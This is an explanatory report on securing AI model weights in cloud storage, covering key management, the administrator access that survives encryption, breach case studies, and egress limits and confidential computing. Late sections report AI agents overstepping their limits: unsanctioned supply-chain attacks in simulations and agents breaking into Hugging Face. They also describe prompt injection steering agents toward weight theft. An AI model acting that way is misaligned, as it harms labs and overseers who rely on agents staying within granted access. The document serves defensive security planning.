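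Some labs may prefer to generate this key themselves and import it, which vendors call "bring your own key". The name can mislead, because the provider holds a working copy and uses it like any other key in its KMS. The main advantages are that the lab keeps a backup elsewhere and can delete the provider's copy immediately.

With a dedicated HSM, the lab manages a cluster of devices that no other customer uses, but the devices are still in the provider's data centres. On AWS, the cluster must have at least two active HSMs in separate locations before the lab can create keys for the KMS. According to AWS, the KMS logs in to the cluster with its own account and stays logged in while the two are connected. The lab can cut that connection at any time, which stops the KMS from using the keys.

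Keeping keys outside the cloud provider changes the trust relationship between lab and provider the most. According to AWS's *External key stores*, when a storage service needs a data key, AWS's key management service (KMS) generates one and encrypts it with AWS's own key material. The KMS then sends the encrypted key to a proxy, a program run by the lab, which passes it to the lab's key manager for a second round of encryption. Neither side can open the data key alone, because each has to remove its own layer of encryption. The proxy can also apply the lab's own rules to each request, and an intruder who controls only the lab's cloud account can't change those rules. Google sells a similar service called Cloud External Key Manager, and Microsoft announced one for Azure in 2025.

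External keys stop the provider from opening a stored checkpoint without the lab's participation, but the provider's machines still handle the readable weights whenever the lab uses the checkpoint on them. After the double encryption, the KMS gives the storage service a readable data key so that it can encrypt the file. When the service later decrypts the file, the double encryption is reversed and the KMS gives the service the readable key again.

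AWS's *Key stores* rates all its options as equally secure and says external key stores are "not recommended". The equal rating is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider and the lab trusts AWS. It is less convincing if the lab worries about AWS or about a court order served on AWS, since AWS says that external stores let the customer control the root of trust. AWS has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its standard service, but its warning about the reliability of external stores is well founded.

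### When the key service fails

A server that has already loaded the weights can keep answering requests without the KMS. A server that starts or restarts during a KMS outage can't decrypt its checkpoint, so the lab gradually loses capacity as machines fail. A training run is more vulnerable because hardware faults are frequent and it may have to reload a checkpoint after each one.

AWS promises 99.999% availability for its standard KMS, including imported keys. This allows about 26 seconds of downtime in a 30-day month, and the remedy for missing the target is a bill credit. The promise doesn't apply to dedicated HSM clusters or external key managers. With an external key, the KMS reports a failure if the lab's system takes longer than half a second to respond, including one retry. For example, AWS says a server won't start if the lab's key manager is unavailable to unlock its disk.

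Dedicated and external systems also handle fewer requests per second. This needn't be a problem for weights, because a lab can use one data key for a whole checkpoint. A thousand servers restarting together would then make a thousand requests. If the lab instead gave every one-mebibyte piece its own data key, a single server would make about 1.9 million requests to load a two-terabyte model.

Losing an external key is worse than losing the connection to it, because the lab can never again decrypt the checkpoints encrypted under that key. The provider backs up keys it generates in its standard KMS. For a lab aiming at SL2, a customer-controlled key in the provider's KMS is usually the best compromise. It satisfies the requirement for a KMS and gives the lab control over access without making it run a critical service. External keys mostly protect against the provider and governments, which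 are well beyond the attackers SL2 aims to stop.

### Key policies and separate administrators

A key policy lists which identities may perform which operations with a key, and under what conditions. AWS has separate permissions for managing a key and for using it. A lab can therefore let its storage administrators create containers and move files without allowing them to decrypt anything. Its key administrators can disable keys or change policies without access to the stored checkpoints.

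Machines also need different permissions depending on their work. A server that only runs the finished model needs to decrypt existing data keys but has no reason to request new ones, while a job that only writes checkpoints needs to request new keys but not decrypt existing ones. Most training jobs need to do both because they have to resume from a saved checkpoint after a failure.

This separation protects against some common mistakes. If someone accidentally makes a storage container public, an anonymous visitor has permission to read the encrypted checkpoint but not to use its key, so the storage service refuses the request.

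The separation is weaker against the administrators themselves. A key administrator who can edit the policy may be able to add themselves to the list of people who can decrypt. At a small lab, the same few engineers may manage both storage and keys. The NSA and its partners recommend two-person control for access to weights, meaning that no privileged user can act alone. A key policy doesn't provide this by default, so the lab has to build an approval process around it.

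### What rotation changes

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one. Many security standards require this at regular intervals, and AWS lets customers set the interval from 90 days to about seven years. But rotating the outer key does not re-encrypt the weights.

Suppose a lab saves a checkpoint in January and rotates the outer key in June. The KMS creates a new version of the key for future requests and keeps the old one. When a server loads the January checkpoint in July, the KMS identifies which version encrypted the checkpoint's data key and uses that version to decrypt it. AWS keeps every earlier version until the customer deletes the whole key. Because the data key stays the same, the lab doesn't have to re-encrypt the two-terabyte checkpoint.

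AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* states that rotating a KMS key does not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key. A thief who obtained the readable data key before a rotation can still use it afterwards. To respond to the theft, the lab has to generate a new data key, re-encrypt the checkpoint and destroy every copy encrypted under the old key. Even that doesn't help if the thief has already copied the encrypted file.

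The lab can also move a data key from one outer key to another, for example to put a checkpoint under a stricter policy. The KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again under the new outer key, without revealing it to the caller. This takes a single small request and does not change the data key either.

AWS argued in 2024 that scheduled rotation in its KMS "offers limited security benefits". Rotation traditionally protects against leaked or overused keys. AWS's outer keys never leave the HSMs in readable form, which makes a leak unlikely. To prevent overuse, the HSMs derive a fresh encryption key from the outer key for every request, and AWS calculates that one outer key can safely handle more than 2^50 (about a quadrillion) requests. NIST's key management guidance, which AWS quotes, also allows keys that encrypt other keys to remain in use for years. The argument depends on the HSMs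 working as described, but rotation wouldn't help much if they didn't, since the new key would be in the same HSMs as the old one.

### Deleting a key to destroy data

A lab that wants to retire a model may have encrypted copies in several storage systems and backups. Finding and overwriting every copy is difficult, but if they all depend on one outer key, deleting that key makes them all unreadable at once. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. NSA and its partners include irretrievable deletion of keys in their advice on secure disposal.

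Deleting a key makes only encrypted copies of the weights unreadable. A plaintext copy in a server's cache or a researcher's directory remains readable, as does any encrypted copy whose data key someone has saved. If the lab keeps its keys in dedicated hardware security modules (HSMs), AWS makes a "best effort" to remove a deleted key from the lab's cluster, but the lab may have to delete any remaining key material from the cluster and its backups by hand.

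Labs also have to decide in advance how much a single key should protect. If one outer key covers every model, the lab can't delete it without destroying all of them. A separate key for each model lets the lab destroy one and keep the rest, and AWS's default limit of 100,000 keys per account in each region is ample for this. To destroy a single checkpoint, the lab could instead delete its encrypted data key, but it would have to find every copy of that key.

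If someone deletes a key by accident or maliciously, a lab could lose a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. AWS therefore makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. Nobody can use the key during this period, but the customer can still cancel the deletion. Google waits 30 days by default. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, although someone with the right permission can purge a key sooner unless the lab has blocked this. On AWS, however, a customer can delete the provider's copy of an imported key immediately.

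The waiting period before a key is deleted may not reveal that a system still needs it. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that when a server attaches an encrypted disk, the hardware keeps the data key for as long as the disk stays attached. If the outer key is disabled, the disk keeps working until someone detaches it and tries to attach it again. AWS warns that such a disk can run for months without contacting the KMS, so its key may look unused. AWS recommends disabling a key and watching for errors before scheduling its deletion, but a lab should also restart the systems that might depend on the key.

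The same delay limits what a lab can do during a break-in. Disabling the outer key blocks new requests to the KMS quickly, but some AWS services keep data keys for between five minutes and 24 hours, and attached disks keep them longer. An intruder on a server that has already loaded the model can keep reading the weights from memory.

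## What an administrator can reach despite encryption

Cloud storage decrypts a checkpoint for any identity that the lab's policies allow to read it, and a running model needs its weights in readable form. An attacker who controls such an identity, or a machine running the model, can therefore copy the weights without breaking any encryption. Administrators are best placed to do this because they can change permissions or run any code on the systems that store or use the weights. Someone who steals an administrator's credentials gains the same power.

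### Storage that decrypts on request

AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* says that a logged-in user with permission reads encrypted and unencrypted files in the same way. For example, a customer can create a link that lets anyone who has it download a file, whether or not the file is encrypted.

Microsoft's Azure Storage also encrypts and decrypts files without any change to the customer's programs, according to Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features*. It does the decrypting even when the customer manages the key. This makes encryption easy to adopt, but the service will decrypt a checkpoint for a thief using an engineer's credentials just as it would for the engineer.

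A customer-managed key protects files differently on AWS and Azure. On AWS, anyone reading a file encrypted with such a key needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. On Azure, the storage account has permission to use the key and uses it for anyone allowed to read the file. An Azure customer can keep access to the key separate from permission to read the file by encrypting the file before uploading it, or by holding the key and sending it with each request to Azure's object storage.

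For customers whose compliance rules require two layers of encryption, AWS can encrypt each file twice with AES-256, under two separate keys. The same storage service applies and removes both layers, so anyone with permission to read the file still gets plaintext.

AWS also lets the customer send the key with each request. With this option, permission to read the file is not enough on either service. AWS switched the option off by default for new storage containers in April 2026, so a lab has to enable it. The lab also has to supply the key to every server that loads the model, and whoever controls one of those servers can take the key.

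### Readable weights in memory

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the accelerators multiply their inputs by the weights. Guo and Tomlinson note that the processors often must reload the weights for every token from fast memory packaged with the accelerator. An answer of 500 tokens can therefore require 500 passes through the weights. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and one pass can serve several users, but the full set must stay available while the service runs.

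Keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them in software just before each use would be too slow. Decrypting a 2 TB model takes one processor core more than eight minutes, so even a thousand cores would need half a second for each token. Confidential computing uses dedicated hardware to protect memory, but the baseline does not include it.

A large model also has to be split among accelerators. Holding 2 TB of weights takes at least 11 accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, so an intruder who reads the memory of one machine may get only part of the model. However, the machine needs permission to load its part from storage, and in many set-ups that permission covers the whole checkpoint, so the intruder may be able to use it to get the rest.

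Copying within a training cluster may be hard to notice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of existing standards, finds that the networks linking accelerators lack the inspection points that conventional security tools rely on. It also warns that common monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of traffic. An intruder could exploit this by copying weights from several machines onto one with an outside connection.

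### Five kinds of administrator

An administrator's access depends on which system they control. The table below covers a lab that encrypts its checkpoints before uploading them, controls the outer key in the provider's key management system (KMS) and does not use confidential computing.

| Administrator | Sees only ciphertext? | Can obtain the data key? | Can read weights in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
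| Storage only | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud account | No | Usually, by changing who may use the outer key | Usually, by gaining control of a machine that runs the model |
| Root on a serving machine | No | Yes, by using the machine's identity | Yes |
| Cluster scheduler | No | Yes, by running a job under an identity that may decrypt | Usually, by running code on the machines |
| Provider operator | Depends on the job; storage staff do | Not from the KMS, if it works as designed; possibly from a server's memory | Possibly, through the hypervisor or a hardware management controller |

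An administrator with access only to storage can create containers, move files and restore backups. They can copy an encrypted checkpoint but can't decrypt it. They may also be able to delete or replace checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, because checkpoints are needed to recover a training run and are also portable copies of the model.

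**Cloud account.** The administrator of the lab's cloud account controls its identities and their permissions. An administrator without permission to decrypt can usually get it by editing the key's policy, taking on a role that already has permission, or starting a new machine with that role. A lab can write a key policy that excludes its account administrators, but this only works if they can't change the policy. The provider logs changes like these to access, which is one reason SL2 requires a log that nobody can edit.

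**Root on a serving machine.** Root is the account with full control of an operating system. An administrator with root can inspect the programs running on the machine, including the one that holds the weights, so they don't need the key. They can also use the machine's identity to request the data key from the KMS, which receives the same kind of request from the serving software. Of the five administrators, this one has the most direct access, and storage encryption does almost nothing to limit it.

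A **cluster scheduler** assigns jobs to machines. Guo and Tomlinson name two common ones, Slurm and Kubernetes. The scheduler's administrator can decide what code runs, where and under which identity, and so can reach the weights without logging in to a serving machine. A scheduler may control thousands of machines, so its administrator can have much wider access than someone with root on one machine.

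Ordinary users of a cluster can sometimes gain similar access. Schedulers often run each job in a container to isolate it from other jobs on the same machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious program may break out of its container and reach the underlying machine or the memory of other jobs on it. The user running that program would then have much the same access as root on that machine.

A cloud provider's employee who replaces failed disks handles only encrypted data. Staff who maintain the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, may have much more access. The hypervisor controls the memory of every virtual machine on its host, so anyone who can alter it could in principle read the weights a lab has loaded there. Working for the provider doesn't automatically bring this access, because providers can build hosts that employees have no routine way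 to log in to.

Renting a whole physical server removes the provider's hypervisor but usually leaves the baseboard management controller. This small, separate computer on the motherboard works independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson report that the controller can change startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. They also cite vulnerabilities that leak credentials, give an attacker full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller to the server.

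Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so wiping a server may not remove an intruder. A customer with full control of a rented physical server could leave such firmware behind for the next customer. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving their network the highest level of protection. The provider is mostly responsible for this in a cloud data centre, but a lab that runs its own data centre has to do it itself.

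### How intruders and researchers reached readable data

The following three incidents involved bank records, research storage and email, not frontier model weights. They show how valid access, or something a computer accepts as valid, gets around encryption.

#### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 an intruder obtained personal information on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards from the bank Capital One. The bank kept the data on servers rented from Amazon. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), prosecutors said the intruder had exploited a misconfigured firewall, and they charged a former Amazon Web Services employee.

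Capital One (2019) said that it encrypted its data as standard but that the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not explain how. This would be expected if the intruder took over an identity with permission to decrypt, which a cloud account administrator or someone with root access to a server could also do.

Separate keys limited the damage at Capital One. The bank had replaced most Social Security and account numbers with generated substitutes, using different keys from those that encrypted the rest of the data. The substitutes stayed protected, and the bank said that more than 99% of Social Security numbers were safe, although the intruder obtained about 140,000 of them. A bank can do much of its work without seeing a customer's Social Security number, but a lab can't easily copy this method because a model can't run on substitutes for its weights.

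#### Microsoft's research storage, 2023

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a link for downloading them from Azure. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the problem, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link also opened 38 terabytes of private data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

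The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives whoever holds it a defined level of access. Its creator can limit a token to reading one file for an hour, but this one gave full control of the entire storage account until 2051. Azure encrypts all storage accounts by default but, as Microsoft had explained when it introduced this feature, decrypts data before returning it. Anyone with the link could therefore download readable files despite the encryption.

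The storage account looked private in its settings. The user's own computer signs this type of token with the account's key, so Azure keeps no record that the token exists. To cancel it, the customer has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Someone with administrator access for an hour can create a token that keeps the data accessible to them for years, and Wiz notes that attackers create such tokens as back doors.

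The token also let its holder overwrite files. The published models were in a format that can run code when someone loads it, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in models that other researchers trusted.

Microsoft (2023) said that the incident exposed no customer data and that Azure had no vulnerability. It revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it. But the researchers had first published a token in July 2020, almost three years earlier. Microsoft's scanning system had detected the link and wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft now recommends that these tokens last an hour or less and cover as few files as possible.

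#### Storm-0558, 2023

The third failure was on the provider's side. In May and June 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 read the Microsoft cloud email of 22 organisations, including the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to the Chinese state.

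When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could sign its own tokens. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but had not done so. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made the business mail service accept it too. Together, these failures gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

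The attack targeted customers' email, not stored weights or a KMS, and did not depend on an administrator or a stolen password. However, cloud storage and key services also rely on the provider's identity system to identify who is making a request. If an attacker could forge identities for those services, the attacker's requests would pass even the lab's carefully written policies.

Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the case doesn't show that every provider was equally exposed.

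The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also collected cloud credentials, but the known loss was benchmark solutions, not weights.

### Whether encryption is still worth having

A lab might reasonably question the value of storage encryption that so many people can get past. *When to Use Amazon S3 Server Side Encryption*, by the security research firm Securosis, calls Amazon's server-side encryption "a checkbox" and advises customers with serious security needs to prioritise other options. This criticism is mostly fair when the provider also controls the key, because everyone with permission to read a file then gets it in plaintext. However, a reader replied that the provider may separate the duties of its own staff, which would still make its encryption better than storing plain data.

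The criticism is much weaker if reading a checkpoint requires separate permission to use the key. Suppose 300 people and automated tools can read a lab's checkpoint store, because backup, monitoring and transfer software all use it, but only 20 of them can use the key. If an attacker steals one of the 300 credentials at random, the chance of getting readable weights from storage falls from 100% to about 7%. A capable attacker will look for the 20 instead of choosing at random, but this takes time and gives the lab more chances to notice. The lab also has far fewer accounts to guard closely.

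Another benefit is the KMS log, which AWS says includes failed attempts to use a key. Records of failed attempts can be especially useful, because an account with no permission to decrypt has little reason to try to open a checkpoint.

Logs help only if someone looks at them and acts. In all three incidents, the company learned of the problem from an outsider. A security researcher told Capital One about its vulnerability in July 2019, almost four months after the intrusion. Wiz told Microsoft about the exposed storage, and the State Department told it about Storm-0558. The department had written its own alert, using a log that came only with a more expensive licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the department's staff investigated anyway.

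A lab should therefore encrypt its checkpoints under a key that has its own access policy. This costs little and protects the weights against many ordinary mistakes, such as making a storage container public or giving a backup account too much access. It does not stop people or programs that can use the key or control a machine running the model. The lab needs other measures against them, such as requiring a second person's approval and limiting outgoing data.

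### AI systems as attackers

The known incidents are too few to show how often attackers gain administrator access at frontier labs. Tests of AI systems give indirect evidence that the necessary skills are becoming easier to obtain. "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks on which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

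In results from May 2026, Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has finished the corporate range too. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

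These figures do not measure the odds of breaking into a frontier lab. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalised for setting off alerts. The attacks also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute's caveat that the model was explicitly directed to attack. But an outsider becomes an administrator by moving from initial access to control of the network, and a model can now do much of that work on a weakly defended network.

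Newer models appear to be stronger. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%.

Attackers can also run open-weight models without the developer's supervision. AISI found that these models had moved closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that this narrower gap does not predict whether they will match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

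An amateur attacker is still unlikely to gain administrator access at a well-defended lab in any single attempt. But AI makes repeated attempts easier and gives individuals some abilities that used to require a skilled team. RAND based its security levels on experts' estimates from 2024 or earlier, before models could complete attacks like these. Its assumptions probably understate what weaker attackers can now do, so a lab that meets SL2 may be less secure against them than RAND intended.

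### AI agents as insiders

Labs also give AI agents access to their internal systems. An agent that repairs failed training jobs or deploys new models needs credentials, often similar to those of the engineer it assists. Guo and Tomlinson count such agents as insiders because they act autonomously. An agent that can run any code on a serving machine has the same access to the weights as a human with root.

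An attacker could use the agent to steal weights even if the agent has no motive to steal them. Agents read error messages, web pages and code written by other people, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a method known as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instructions, the KMS and the storage service receive only a permitted request from a permitted identity.

Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker's help. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target will later install. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its evaluations, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. Neither finding concerns stolen weights.

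SL2's threat model excludes insiders, so SL2 offers little protection against an agent that misuses valid credentials. A lab can reduce the risk by giving each agent its own identity instead of an engineer's. For example, an agent that only restarts failed machines doesn't need permission to decrypt checkpoints. But if it can choose what code those machines run, it can still reach the weights through them.

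## Controls that narrow what administrators can copy

Under the baseline, several kinds of administrator can still copy readable weights. A lab can make this harder by using approval rules to limit who may copy them, limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them, and running the model in hardware that shuts out the machine's own administrators (confidential computing). RAND introduces the first two controls at SL3 and the third at SL4, so all three go beyond the baseline, but a lab at SL2 can adopt them one at a time.

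### Fewer people, and approval for each copy

At SL3, anyone who wants to make a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, needs specific approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the lab records each one.

RAND suggests different limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

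Permissions should also expire. RAND says that nobody should have persistent access and that staff should renew their permissions periodically. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights, but each needs to do so for only four hours a week. If their permissions last only for those hours, the lab has 80 person-hours of copying rights to monitor each week instead of 3,360. A thief who steals one of these accounts at a random moment would have about a 2% chance of being able to copy the weights immediately.

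Approval has to cover code as well as copying, because an engineer who can change the program that loads the weights can make it send them elsewhere. RAND requires at least two people to approve each update to sensitive code. It warns against ways to bypass the rule, such as a "force submit" function or direct access to files that staff normally change through the approval tool. SL4 adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and approving it. Otherwise an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

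A cloud account administrator can often edit the permissions that enforce these rules, so the lab also needs a second approval for changes to key policies, roles and the approval system. It must also guard its emergency accounts, which exist to bypass normal controls.

Two-person approval fails if both people are dishonest, if an attacker takes over both accounts, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. It also does nothing about a readable copy that someone has already obtained. In labs that use AI agents to write and review code, two agents running on the same model are a poor substitute for two people, since a hidden instruction that fools one may also fool the other.

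### Limits on the provider's own staff

A lab's approval rules don't bind the cloud provider's operators. AWS addresses this with its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its current rented servers. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards and leaves only a minimal hypervisor on the main processor. AWS says that its staff cannot log in to these hosts and instead manage them through a restricted set of logged commands, none of which can read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. AWS has put this claim in its service terms, which makes it a contractual promise.

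The British security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. This is useful evidence, but AWS commissioned the review, and a design review doesn't show how every machine runs today. Customers can't inspect the hosts, so they still rely on AWS to deploy the design NCC Group reviewed and to control later updates. The claims also cover only AWS's staff, not the lab's own administrators.

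Google and Microsoft offer controls that regulate staff access without ruling it out. Google's Access Transparency logs when its staff access a customer's content, and its Access Approval lets the customer approve or refuse requests beforehand. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox gives Azure customers a similar choice when an engineer needs their data to resolve a support case. Both companies make exceptions, including for some emergencies and legal demands, so a lab can't rely on these controls to block all staff access.

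A lab that wants a technical barrier on Google Cloud or Azure can rent confidential virtual machines. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only these two clouds then offered NVIDIA H100 accelerators in confidential mode for production use. AWS's promise about Nitro covers more than an approval scheme does, but confidential computing gives the customer signed evidence to check.

### Interfaces that return results but never weights

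SL3 also bars authorised staff, even trusted researchers, from reading the weight files directly. They have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult.

The simplest interface accepts text and returns the tokens the model generates. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other works backwards, accepting gradients that show how that output should change and returning the corresponding gradients for the input. Researchers can use the two together for fine-tuning without seeing the weights in between.

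Interfaces like these are easy to get wrong. For example, a program can copy the whole model through a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight, by calling it once for every weight. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any loss function they choose (the formula that scores a model's output during training), because an engineer could write one that reveals the weights. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, need full access, so a lab that adopts the rule has to rebuild them or move them elsewhere.

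RAND's alternative for the most flexible work is an isolated room where engineers can run any code and see unlimited output. The computers have no outside network connection and no working USB ports or Bluetooth, and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND calls this approach promising, though expensive and hard to scale.

### How much an output limit lets through

A lab can also let researchers run any code they like on a server and restrict what comes out. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1% of the size of the weights per year. One of its examples is a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. For a model of one terabyte:

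400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB a year

3.5 GB ÷ 1,000 GB = 0.35%

The limit of 400 KB an hour need not slow down a researcher reading results on a screen. It allows almost 900 bits a second, and RAND assumes that a person can't read more than about 100.

However, a thief may settle for a compressed copy. If the terabyte consists of 16-bit weights, a 4-bit version takes up 250 GB, so 3.5 GB a year is 1.4% of what the thief needs. RAND therefore advises labs to assume 4-bit weights when they set the limit.

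RAND's other example is much looser. Each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, with a suggested maximum of, say, 50 accounts.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move a 250 GB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour, one connection | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months |

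Fifty full quotas total 60% of the model per year, which is 60 times the ceiling RAND gives for the same type of interface. The quotas work well against one dishonest researcher or one stolen account. They offer much less protection against an administrator who can use all 50 accounts, and none if the administrator can raise the quotas. A lab therefore needs a limit on the total copied across all accounts as well as on each account.

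Even five months may be optimistic for the defender. Many large models contain specialised sections called experts, and RAND notes that a portion of the weights, such as a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. Fifty accounts could move 100 GB in two months.

At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and gives 5% of the weights per year as an example. It wants hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to enforce the limit so that an administrator can't change it in software. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the machines could send about 400 tokens a second to all their users combined. A busy commercial service needs far more than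 that from each copy of a large model. RAND says setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right, because a low limit is realistic for a research server that returns charts and short results but not for one that answers queries from the public.

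Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying a model. Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

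An attacker can respond by copying slowly or by hiding pieces of the weights in traffic that looks like ordinary model output. Labs also have to exempt some fast connections from the limit for legitimate transfers, such as sending a new checkpoint to another data centre. An administrator who controls one of these connections can move a terabyte in minutes.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to stop administrators from reading the weights, whereas output limits slow down administrators who can read them. The processor runs the lab's virtual machine in memory that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to its accelerators with the H100 generation.

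The lab keeps its checkpoint encrypted and releases the data key only after attestation, in which the hardware supplies signed evidence of what is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design of this kind. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor records a measurement, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the software it loads.
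2. The virtual machine asks a key broker, a service outside the machine, for the data key. The broker sends back a random challenge that it will use only once.
3. The processor and the accelerator sign evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key.
4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches a version the lab has approved.
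5. If the checks succeed, the broker encrypts the data key so that only this virtual machine can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and passes the weights to the accelerator over an encrypted path.

The one-time challenge prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. The accelerator signs with credentials derived from a secret key fused into the chip during manufacture. The exchange normally happens only at startup, so it adds no delay to users' requests.

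Data needs separate encryption on its way to the accelerator because the accelerator can't read the virtual machine's protected memory. In NVIDIA's solution, described in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in an ordinary shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the data from there, decrypts it internally and processes it. A host administrator can inspect the bounce buffer but finds only ciphertext.

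Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined this path on H100 accelerators in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and reported several security findings to NVIDIA. For example, they note in their slides that the system encrypts the content of certain commands but not the information that organises the command queue. They conclude that the design protects bulk data, such as weights, but not always the context around it. Much of NVIDIA's system is proprietary, which makes independent checking difficult.

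#### Which administrators it shuts out

Provider operators, and lab staff who manage only the hosts, can no longer access the weights through root on the physical host or control of the hypervisor. Anyone with root inside the confidential virtual machine still can, because the software there works with the decrypted weights. The lab therefore has to build a version of the virtual machine that allows no logins and contains no debugging tools.

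Whoever maintains the broker's list of approved software has similar power. An administrator could add a version that copies the weights to an outside address, and it would pass attestation because it was on the list. Changes to the list therefore need two-person approval, as changes to key policies do. NVIDIA's system is also not designed to protect against flaws in the application, so an attacker who finds one in the serving software may be able to use it to extract weights.

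At SL4, RAND requires more than turning the feature on. The protected environment may run only audited, signed code that the lab has specified in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's responses. The key must be created inside the environment and stay there. A design with an outside broker doesn't strictly meet this condition, since someone who controls the broker may be able to obtain the key. RAND also asks for protection against physical attacks, which it said accelerators lacked in 2024.

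#### The Weight Custody Manifest

Attestation can also protect weights that a developer installs on a customer's machines, where the customer is the administrator. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the confidential computing company OPAQUE has released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to infrastructure that meets them. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

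The standard is still a developer preview. The 91 cases in its public test suite check the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD confidential servers. A lab would have to repeat such a test on the machines it plans to use. The standard also can't detect when an attacker signs with a key extracted from genuine hardware, because the signature is valid.

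### What confidential computing costs in speed

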